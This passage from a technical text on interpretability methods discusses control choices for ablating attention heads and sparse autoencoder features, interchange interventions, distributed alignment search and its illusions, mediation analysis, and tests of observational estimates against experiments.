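About two thirds of the selected heads' effect on copying also appeared on arithmetic. The remaining 0.139 nats, the effect's specificity to copying, exceeded most of the random sets' differences, but not decisively (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the selected heads still had a clearly larger effect on copying than both kinds of control, but the specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Huang therefore claims that the heads' effect in GPT-2 exceeds that of matched controls, but not that it is specific to copying.

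Attributing the difference to copying requires an assumption like parallel trends, namely that general damage from removing these heads would lower the log-probability of the correct answer by the same number of nats on both tasks. Removing random heads gives a rough test of this assumption. On average, it lowered the log-probability by nearly equal amounts, 0.029 nats on copying and 0.018 on arithmetic, but the difference between the tasks for individual random sets usually ranged from −0.130 to 0.163.

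The test is weak for damage as large as that from ablating the selected heads, whose effect on copying was 14 times the random average. General damage might instead be proportional, with copying losing 0.029 / 0.018 = 1.6 nats for every nat lost on arithmetic. The selected heads' 0.273 nats of damage on arithmetic would then imply 0.44 nats of general damage on copying. That is more than the 0.412 nats Huang observed, so general damage could account for the whole effect. The ratio of two such small averages is imprecise, but the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the form of the assumption. A better test would find unselected heads whose ablation does about 0.27 nats of damage on arithmetic and measure the damage on copying.

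The choice of scale matters here, as it does for trends over training. The average log-probability before ablation was −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic. For an answer with these log-probabilities, removing a selected head lowers the probability by 0.15 on copying and by 0.0001 on arithmetic. On the probability scale, almost the whole effect counts as specific to copying, because the probability of the arithmetic answer was already close to zero.

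### Control tasks that cannot show damage

GPT-2 answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, so a specificity test based on accuracy would have subtracted zero whatever the heads did. *CircuitLens* (2026) has a similar problem with its control, a base model that it compares with two versions given further training in mathematical reasoning. Zeroing 46 heads lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 81.0 points in the base model and by 86.0 and 84.2 points in the trained ones. The base model's accuracy fell from 81.20 to 0.23 per cent and could hardly have fallen further, so the differences of 5.0 and 3.2 points do not show that training made the heads more important. The comparison does show that the heads were already critical before the training.

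Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested their control task directly. They studied heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and selected the 100 heads that sent the most attention to the part of an image a question was about. They then blocked these heads' attention to the image while the model named the object in a photo from four options:

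score = fall in the correct answer's probability with the right photo − fall with an unrelated photo

With an unrelated photo, the probability of the designated answer was 0.217 before any edit, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Blocking the heads changed it by at most 0.013 on average, so subtracting this change added noise without removing general damage.

Kadir and Sonntag therefore tried ablating sets of heads whose loss they expected to cause general damage. They also added a control question that the model could answer from the text alone, and blocked attention to the text to check that damage could affect the model's answers to this question.

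| Heads | Fall on photo question, image blocked | Fall on text question, text blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 selected heads | 0.112 | 0.645 |
| 100 heads most attentive to text | 0.002 | 0.415 |
| All 96 heads of three layers | 0.005 | 0.232 |
| 400 random heads | 0.010 | 0.776 |

The other sets of heads could clearly harm the model, but blocking their attention to the image hardly affected its answers about photos. General damage therefore probably doesn't explain the selected heads' effect. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image also did not affect the model's answers to the text question.

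A further experiment compared two edits that were much more alike. Kadir and Sonntag showed the model four photos in a grid and hid from a set of heads either the photo with the answer or another photo of the same size. They made both edits to the same item, so the damage from hiding any photo should cancel. Sets of heads chosen by their attention from the words of the question or the answer produced between 25 and 53 per cent of the largest possible effect. Random sets from the same layers averaged almost zero.

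### Heads with the same layer and the same attention

Heads that attend heavily to images might matter for that reason alone. Kadir and Sonntag drew some control heads from the same layers as the selected heads, and others that were also matched on attention to images. All the effects of blocking the selected heads remained when the controls were matched on attention. The 100 heads with the most attention to images scored −0.002, so attention to images alone did not make a head necessary.

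They reached a different conclusion about steering, which they tested by forcing heads to attend to one photo in the grid and checking whether the answer changed to match it. They selected 12 sets of heads, each with a different version of the selection rule, and none steered better than its layer-matched controls by a statistically significant margin. Individual control sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set as a control, and depending on which set was drawn, almost any selected set could have looked special or useless.

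Testing 12 sets also requires drawing more control sets. With 20 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and multiplying it by 12 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.57. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 control sets for their two strongest candidates. Both exceeded all 250, so each had a corrected p-value of 12/251, or 0.048.

Matched controls can also show how much of an improvement from training is specific to the chosen heads. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, identified 32 heads that the same model uses to compare two images. Training only these heads raised accuracy on matching points between images from 43.0 to 71.2 per cent. Training random heads from the same layers raised it to 67.7 per cent. The random heads sent less than half as much attention from one image to the other as the identified heads did, so Zhang also trained heads matched on that attention,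 and accuracy reached 67.9 per cent. Training other heads therefore produced most of the 28-point gain, and training the identified heads instead added only 3.3 to 3.5 points.

### Removing features of equal size

The choice of control is harder for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector as a sum:

activation ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each feature i has a learned direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ on the current token. Most strengths are zero. Ablating feature i subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation, so the size of the edit depends on both the feature's strength and the length of its direction.

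In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the effect of removing features that their analysis had linked to particular words with the effect of removing control features that had no such link. Each control came from the same layer as the linked feature, was active at the same position in the same prompt, and had a direction of nearly the same length. Removing a linked feature changed the raw score of its word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while removing the control changed the same score by 0.02 to 0.13.

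This control rules out differences in the prompt and in the length of the direction, but not in how strongly the features were active. Liu and Deng used a prompt on which the linked feature was at its most active, whereas the control only had to be active. If the strengths were 50 and 5, the first edit would be ten times as large, which would be enough to explain a roughly tenfold difference in effect. The outcome also favoured the linked feature because it was that feature's own word. Liu and Deng found a large difference in the whole distribution over next words as well, which answers the objection about the choice of word but not the one about strength.

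Other studies match the amount removed more closely. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used control features that activated about as often and, on average, about as strongly as the selected ones. In one task, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing a matched set of nine left it at 93.6 per cent on average across 20 sets. The small effect of removing the matched sets greatly strengthens the claim about the selected features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a more exact method, which adds random features to the control set until ablating the set removes a combined vector about as long as the one removed by ablating the target.

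Features with nearly the same direction can still make poor substitutes for each other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features from autoencoders trained on the same image network with different random seeds. The squared difference between the two removed vectors, relative to the size of the first, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ measures how similarly the features' strengths vary across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the overall strengths equal, but ρ is 0.5, the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for removing nothing. Li found that ablating the paired feature closely reproduced the original effect on the network's output for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the network and layer. When Li shuffled the pairs, the share was zero.

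The effect of removing a feature also depends on the type of autoencoder. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to a single word. This lowered the word's score in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. But with one family of autoencoders, the word returned to near its original rank at least 96 per cent of the time. A feature that looks necessary in one autoencoder may therefore have a less important counterpart in another.

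### When matching removes part of the effect

Matching on a head's layer is usually safe because the architecture fixes the layer before training. Matching on size or attention is less safe, since a component may matter because it writes a large vector or attends widely. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 4 and removing it raises the loss by 0.4 nats. Removing other heads that write vectors of that length raises the loss by 0.3 nats, and removing the average head raises it by 0.03. Matching on size then reduces the estimated effect from 0.37 nats, which measures how much the model depends on the head, to 0.1 nats, which measures what is special about the head's output beyond its size. Size matching is therefore the right choice only for a claim about what is special about the output beyond its size.

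*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can change a result. The researchers edited the input to a model of brain recordings, either filtering out the alpha rhythm, a prominent brain wave, or applying a sham filter. At full strength, the alpha filter changed the activity of the autoencoder's features 7.33 times as much as the sham. When the two filters distorted the signal equally, the ratio was 1.42. When each full-strength effect was divided by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, meaning the sham had the larger effect per unit of energy. The alpha rhythm contains a lot of energy, which may be part of why the model responds to it, so no single ratio is correct for every claim.

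Matching on a consequence of the edit is even riskier. When Zhang blocked the selected heads' attention between two images, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, but it fell by only 3.1 among items whose residual stream stayed within its normal range of lengths. Abnormal activations may have caused most of the loss, or the items that stayed in range may have depended less on the heads to begin with, since the edit determined which items those were. Zhang avoided this problem by spreading each token's attention evenly over the other image while keeping the total the same. Nearly all items then stayed in range, and accuracy still fell by 17.2 points, compared with at most 3.6 for any control heads.

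The matching variable can even contain the outcome. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two ways of calculating feature strengths to build edits intended to switch a model's next word between "is" and "are". They matched the second edit's strength to the first's, measuring strength either by the edit's length or by how far it shifted the distribution over next words. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the two edits' effects differed by an average of 0.181 on the model's raw score scale after matching on length, but only 0.021 after matching on the shift. The second edit reproduced 164 of the first edit's 175 switches after matching on length, and all 175 after matching on the shift.

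Part of that closer agreement is automatic, because the matched distribution includes "is" and "are". If these were the only possible next words, any two edits that favoured the same word and shifted the distribution equally would have the same effect on the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore also matched the shift over all words except these two. The average difference rose slightly, to 0.029, and two switches were lost. In a similar test with "himself" and "herself", matching that excluded the two answers made the edits agree less than they did with no matching.

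## What do interchange interventions establish, and what do they assume?

An interchange intervention tests a claim about what information an activation holds. The researcher replaces the activation with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. This test is more specific than ablation, which can show that a network needs a component for a task but not what the component stores. Because the researcher sets the activation, confounding is no longer the main threat. The remaining assumptions are about what else the swap changed inside the network and how the researcher chose what to swap.

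### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first stores the sum of two of them. This hypothesis is itself a small causal model:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The network outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6). The researcher saves the activations that supposedly hold S in the source run and writes them into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add S = 4 + 5 = 9 from the source to c = 3 from the base and output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the swapped activations play no part in the sum, while an output of 15 would suggest that they carry all three numbers.

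Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the general relation. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations in the network, along with a function that translates the group's values into values of the variable. Groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to none. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the alignment can translate,

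translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

Researchers usually take the translation from the algorithm. The network's activations on (4, 5, 6) count as "S = 9" because 4 + 5 = 9. If two inputs with different sums produced the same activations, no such translation would exist and the hypothesis would fail.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show an exact abstraction. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes in four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, so a program can test them all. A language model has far too many inputs to test exhaustively, so researchers test a sample.

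### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

The score depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher tests. The swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) cannot even show which two numbers the network adds first, because the source exceeds the base by 3 in every position. A less regular source separates the hypotheses:

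| Source, with base (1, 2, 3) | Prediction if S = a + b | If S = a + c | If S = b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 7, 9) | 14 | 15 | 17 |

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, compared rival hypotheses about how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, follows an instruction to answer yes only if an amount lies between two prices. Two of the hypotheses involved checking the amount against the lower price alone or against each price separately. For both, the accuracy of the swaps matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy of 85 per cent. Swap accuracy peaked at about 72 per cent for two others, in which the model stores the midpoint of the price range or the range as a whole.

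All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so the model's ordinary answers could not be used to distinguish them. Swaps along random directions scored about 50 per cent for the first two hypotheses and 60 per cent for the others. The successful hypotheses beat their baseline by about 35 points and the unsuccessful ones by about 12. Even so, the method did not narrow the possibilities to fewer than two hypotheses.

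### Learning which part of an activation to swap

A variable need not have neurons to itself. Suppose a layer of the adding network contains h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and the output is h₁. The layer's state is (6, 0) on the base and (15, 3) on the source. Swapping h₁ alone gives 15, and swapping h₂ alone leaves the output at 6, so neither neuron holds S. But S = (h₁ + h₂) / 2, so a researcher can swap it by changing both neurons together. For a direction v of length 1, the swap is

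patched state = base state + ((source state − base state) · v) v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, this adds 6 to each neuron. The patched state is (12, 6), and the output is 12, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions. The search then performs many swaps, rotating the coordinates in which it makes them to bring the patched network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues' version also learns how many dimensions to use for each variable.

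In Alpaca, the rotation was a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million entries. Unlike ordinary activation patching, which fits no parameters, a search over this many adjustable values can overfit, so researchers have to evaluate it on pairs that were not used in training.

### Direct and indirect effects

Interchange interventions also measure how much of an input's effect passes through an activation. Economists and epidemiologists call this causal mediation analysis, and the activation is the mediator. If A(x) is the activation on input x, and Y(x, A(x′)) is the output on x with the activation from x′, then

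total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x, A(x′)) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x′, A(x)) − Y(x)

The indirect effect is the result of an interchange intervention with x as the base and x′ as the source. In the toy network from the first section, changing the topic from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 3 on Y. The indirect effect, through A, is 1, and the direct effect, which bypasses A, is 2.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this method to gender bias in language models. They replaced an occupation such as "nurse" with an explicitly gendered word and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions passed through each neuron or attention head. A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect, and some components amplified it while others counteracted it.

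Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose that A = U and Y = A × U. Switching U from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because changing one factor alone leaves the product at zero. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, which measures the indirect part from the other end:

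total effect = direct effect + (Y(x′) − Y(x′, A(x)))

The term in brackets is 1 in this example. Copying activations only from x′ into x would miss this mediator, but copying them from x into x′ would find it.

### What control over the network secures

Mediation analysis on people needs strong assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four. Three rule out confounding between treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, and mediator and outcome. The fourth is cross-world independence, which requires a person's potential outcomes under one treatment to be independent of the value their mediator would take under another.

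Suppose a drug affects the risk of a stroke partly by lowering blood pressure. Calculating its direct effect requires the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but has the blood pressure they would have had without it. Nobody can observe this combination. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that even randomising both treatment and mediator does not identify such effects without untestable assumptions. Without assuming cross-world independence, researchers may be able to identify only a range of possible effects, which *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives.

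A researcher can run the network on x, save the activation, and write it into a run on x′. This gives Y(x′, A(x)) directly for that pair of inputs, so cross-world independence is unnecessary. The three assumptions about confounding are also unnecessary for this effect, because the researcher sets both the input and the activation. None of the observational designs in the earlier sections avoids all of these assumptions.

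An interchange intervention establishes only that a particular change to the input has a particular effect through the swapped activations. If "nurse" is replaced with a more or less common word, the indirect effect includes the influence of word frequency. As with ablation, the result also depends on the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues note that this choice can change which components look important.

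### States that the network never reaches

If two inputs have the same length, copying a layer's residual stream at every position from the source run cannot create an unnatural state, because the rest of the computation is then identical to the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effect of this swap equals the total effect of changing the input. The swap cannot show where the network stores a variable, because it succeeds at every layer.

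Smaller swaps can locate a variable more precisely, but they combine parts of two runs, which can create a state outside the natural ones. In the adding network, the patched state (12, 6) is harmless because the input (4, 5, 3) produces the same state. In Grant and colleagues' disc example, described in the first section, the combined state falls outside the natural states.

An interchange intervention can give a valid result even if it puts the network in a state that no input produces. Consider a network that takes one number x, computes three activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. It copies x to the output through h₃. Replacing h₃ on an input of 1 with its value on an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input. The output becomes 5, because h₃ determines the output here just as it does on ordinary inputs.

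### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, designed this copying network to show how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. The activation h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call it causally disconnected. The activation h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two:

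base state (1, 0, 1), source state (5, 0, 5), patched state (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is exactly what a successful swap of x should give, although the swap did not change h₃. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, and the swap transferred half of it to h₂, which the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on information about the order of the names, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in that block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference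 for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A value above 100 means that the swap reversed the average preference.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero eliminates most of the effect. Swapping all of the block's activations even strengthens the model's preference slightly. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects, though the researchers had to approximate the disconnected part there, using directions that don't affect where three important attention heads attend. They concluded that the direction in the feed-forward block activates a dormant pathway, while the one in the residual stream is genuine.

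Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They argue that the copying network shows a flaw in the test. Removing the disconnected part of the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

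This calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the line that the remainder spans, which requires rescaling the remainder to length 1. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes. However, removing the disconnected part of the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same line, so that direction also passes, and the test cannot distinguish the two in this network.

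Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small example are artificial, because rotating the coordinates can put the illusory direction in the role of h₃. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, although the model solves over 90 per cent of the sentences. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in log-odds more informative, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three shifts of this size would together change it.

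Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to make the model give the source's answer. This criticism does not apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

Both sides can be right about different claims. The feed-forward direction does influence the model, which matters to someone who wants to control it. But the result for the whole block is strong evidence against the claim that the model normally uses this direction to find the name. Two parts of the block could carry the name order and cancel each other out, in which case the learned direction would be genuine. Makelov and colleagues consider this but find it implausible, because their argument implies that such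 directions exist in nearly every feed-forward block between two components that exchange the information.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why learned directions so often outperform whole-state swaps. If a swap is small enough for the network to respond approximately linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the source state minus the base state is (3, 4) and the output reads only the first coordinate:

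| Swap | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 3 |
| Along (2, 1)/√5 | 4 |
| Along (1, −2)/√5 | −1 |

Swapping only the component along (2, 1)/√5 does better than swapping the whole state only because it leaves out a part that counteracts the change in output. The direction does not necessarily represent the concept more cleanly. If training rewards larger effects, distributed alignment search will tend to select such directions.

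Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where the whole-state effect equals the total effect of the input. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, distributed alignment search with its usual objective moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the total effect instead of rewarding larger effects, the learned effect came close to the total effect across fourteen models. The usual objective also produced effects at some places inside the networks where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

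Comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole state helps check the effect's size, but it does not settle whether the direction is genuine. In the copying network, the illusory direction and the whole state both raise the output by 4, so the comparison does not expose the illusion. In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7 versus 123.6), even though the other evidence suggests that the direction is genuine. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide such an excess because it counts only whether the answer changes, not how far the log-odds move.

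### How flexible the alignment can be

An alignment can also find a variable that the network has not computed. Suppose a layer of the adding network copies its inputs, so its state is (a, b, c). A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) adds 3 to each of the first two numbers, which gives (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12. The same direction works for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis S = a + b scores 100 per cent at a layer that has added nothing. A further test, such as trying to swap a without b, is needed to distinguish this layer from one that stores only the sum and c.

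A rotation succeeds here because the hypothesis involves only addition. It could not generally extract a variable such as "a equals b" from the raw inputs, but a more flexible map could. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

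- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has states that produce each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and compute the variable from it. After the swap, the map can output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

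Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models from the Pythia suite, including some that could not do the task, using sentences with two names like those in the GPT-2 study. Flexible nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, although less accurately. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained version of the 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

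Sutter and colleagues partly defend the method by noting that their theorem shows a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This limits the theorem more than their experiments, in which the maps still succeeded on random networks when tested on held-out data.

Another reply is to keep the map linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. This suggests that the restriction has excluded few real cases so far, but most searches have used linear methods, which would tend to miss nonlinear representations. Some small recurrent networks have them. Geiger and colleagues therefore oppose building linearity into the theory and would treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

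The same trade-off arises with probes, where a powerful classifier can learn a task from its labels. As with probes, it helps to apply the same kind of map to an untrained network for comparison. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear maps did much better on the trained 410-million-parameter model than on its untrained version, while the most flexible maps did equally well on both, so only the linear result depended on what the model had learned.

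### The assumptions side by side

Interchange interventions require assumptions about the edit and the alignment instead of assumptions about how treated and untreated cases differ. In the table, "secured" means the method guarantees the condition, and "doubtful" means the condition often fails in a network. The other entries describe what a researcher has to argue for.

| Condition | Interchange intervention | Difference-in-differences | Instrument | Cutoff | Matching |
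|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding | Secured for the edit itself | Parallel trends | Instrument is unrelated to the confounders | Average potential outcomes are continuous at the cutoff | Matched properties cover every confounder |
| Nothing else changes with the cause | Swap moves only the intended variable and activates no dormant pathway | No earlier copies of the text and no other change specific to the treated group | Instrument affects the outcome only through the cause | Nothing else changes at the cutoff | Matched cases do not differ in another cause |
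| Activations are natural | Doubtful for partial swaps | Secured | Secured for input edits, doubtful for nudges to activations | Secured | Secured |
| Comparison cases exist | Secured, because the researcher creates them | Untreated texts remain | Instrument changes the cause | Enough cases lie close to the cutoff on both sides | Treated and untreated cases share the matched properties |
| No interference | Secured between separate inputs | Doubtful, because texts share weights | Secured between separate inputs, doubtful for training data | Doubtful for strings in a vocabulary | Secured between separate inputs, doubtful for training data |
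| Measurement fits the concept | Alignment map is not so flexible that it does the computation | Outcome keeps its meaning between checkpoints | Measured activation corresponds to the supposed cause | Measurement works alike on both sides | Labels capture the concept |
| Cases that the result covers | Input pairs like those tested | Treated texts, on average | Compliers | Cases at the cutoff | Cases with a match |

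## Do observational estimates agree with interventions on the same network?

Researchers can test an observational design by applying it where an experiment has already measured the effect. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this for the National Supported Work Demonstration, a programme that randomly assigned people with poor job prospects to a temporary job or to a control group. In 1978, after the programme, the men who had taken part earned $886 more than the controls. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do.

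The men in the surveys were mostly much better off than the trainees before the programme. In one comparison group, they had earned about $16,000 more, so comparing earnings afterwards gave an effect of −$15,578. Difference-in-differences removed most of this error, but its estimates still ranged from −$1,637 to $1,714 across six comparison groups. Three were within one standard error of the experiment's estimate of $886, but nobody could have identified them without the experiment. Adjusting for age lowered the largest estimate from $1,714 to $195.

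Comparing earnings from before the programme did not reliably expose bad estimates either. For women, the experiment gave an effect of $851. One survey group closely resembled the female trainees before the programme, in earnings and other characteristics, but the estimate based on that group was still about $2,100 too high.

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern matching and weighting methods on a subset of the men, for whom the experimental estimate was $1,794. Several methods came close to this figure with controls from one of the surveys. But the same methods gave large negative effects on earnings in 1975, before the training, when the true effect was zero. The close match on later earnings was therefore weak evidence that the assumptions held. Even when the average was close, the methods made large errors for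 men with particular characteristics, with estimated effects ranging from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

### Repeating the test in a network

This test is easy to run in a frozen network. A researcher records an activation A and the output Y on ordinary texts, estimates the effect of A from these records, and then runs the same texts again with A changed. In the toy network from the first section, changing A would show that the researcher should adjust for the topic but not for V. The researcher can also compare the answers text by text, whereas LaLonde had to compare averages because nobody was in both groups.

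Effects of training are much more expensive to check, because the researcher has to retrain the model without the texts in question.

LaLonde compared observational and experimental estimates in the same unit, dollars, but most published comparisons on networks are looser. They edit a direction or a set of components that a method has picked out and measure how strongly the model's behaviour changes. This shows which methods find good places to edit, but not whether an observational estimate has the right size, because a probe's accuracy does not predict any particular change in the output.

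### Directions found by probes and by averages

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one feature. "The author near the senators" calls for "is", for instance, and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". For each task, they learned the directions from 400 examples, swapped activations along them on 100 others, and scored each swap by

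effect = log (odds of "are" against "is" after the swap / the same odds before it)

when the swap was from the plural sentence into the singular one. They took the best position in the sentence at each layer and averaged over layers and tasks.

One of the methods was distributed alignment search, which chooses its direction by trying out swaps and so can learn to force almost any output. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task with the same sentences but with "dog" and "give" as the target words. These are the results for six of the methods in the largest model:

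| Method | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe and the difference in means used only recorded activations and labels, so the swaps tested them on something they had not optimised. Both passed. The probe's score of 3.42 means that a swap typically multiplied the odds by about 31. Alignment search had nearly three times the probe's score but fell behind it after the subtraction. (The second figure can exceed the first because some swaps moved the control words the wrong way.)

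CausalGym scores methods higher when they produce larger effects, but a larger effect is not always a more accurate estimate. The effect of changing the noun itself would be a closer equivalent of LaLonde's benchmark. Intervening on a learned direction can produce a larger effect than that, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found for movie reviews.

### Circuits chosen by gradients

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, applies a similar test to circuits, which are sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. It leaves the circuit alone and replaces the activations outside it with values from a contrasting input. If m is the model's preference for the correct answer, measured as a difference in raw scores, then

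faithfulness = (m with only the circuit left − m with everything replaced) / (m of the intact model − m with everything replaced)

A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the model's preference. The benchmark tests circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network, and measures the error as the area between the faithfulness curve and 1.

Many of the methods it tests rely on attribution, which uses gradients to estimate what replacing each connection would do. This is not an observational design in the economists' sense, since a gradient is the exact effect of a very small edit. But it is a cheap estimate that the benchmark checks against full-sized edits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results as of November 2025. The table gives errors on two tasks, completing sentences with one of two names and answering multiple-choice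 questions about the colours of objects:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Choice, Qwen-2.5 | Choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution from a single gradient | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Attribution averaged over several gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | – | 0.04 | – |
| Attribution without unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

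The last method drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data, then optimises the choice among the rest. It matched or beat the other methods at completing names, but on multiple choice in Llama its error was five times that of the simplest attribution method. Success on one task therefore does not reliably predict success on another, as was also true of comparison groups in the job-training data.

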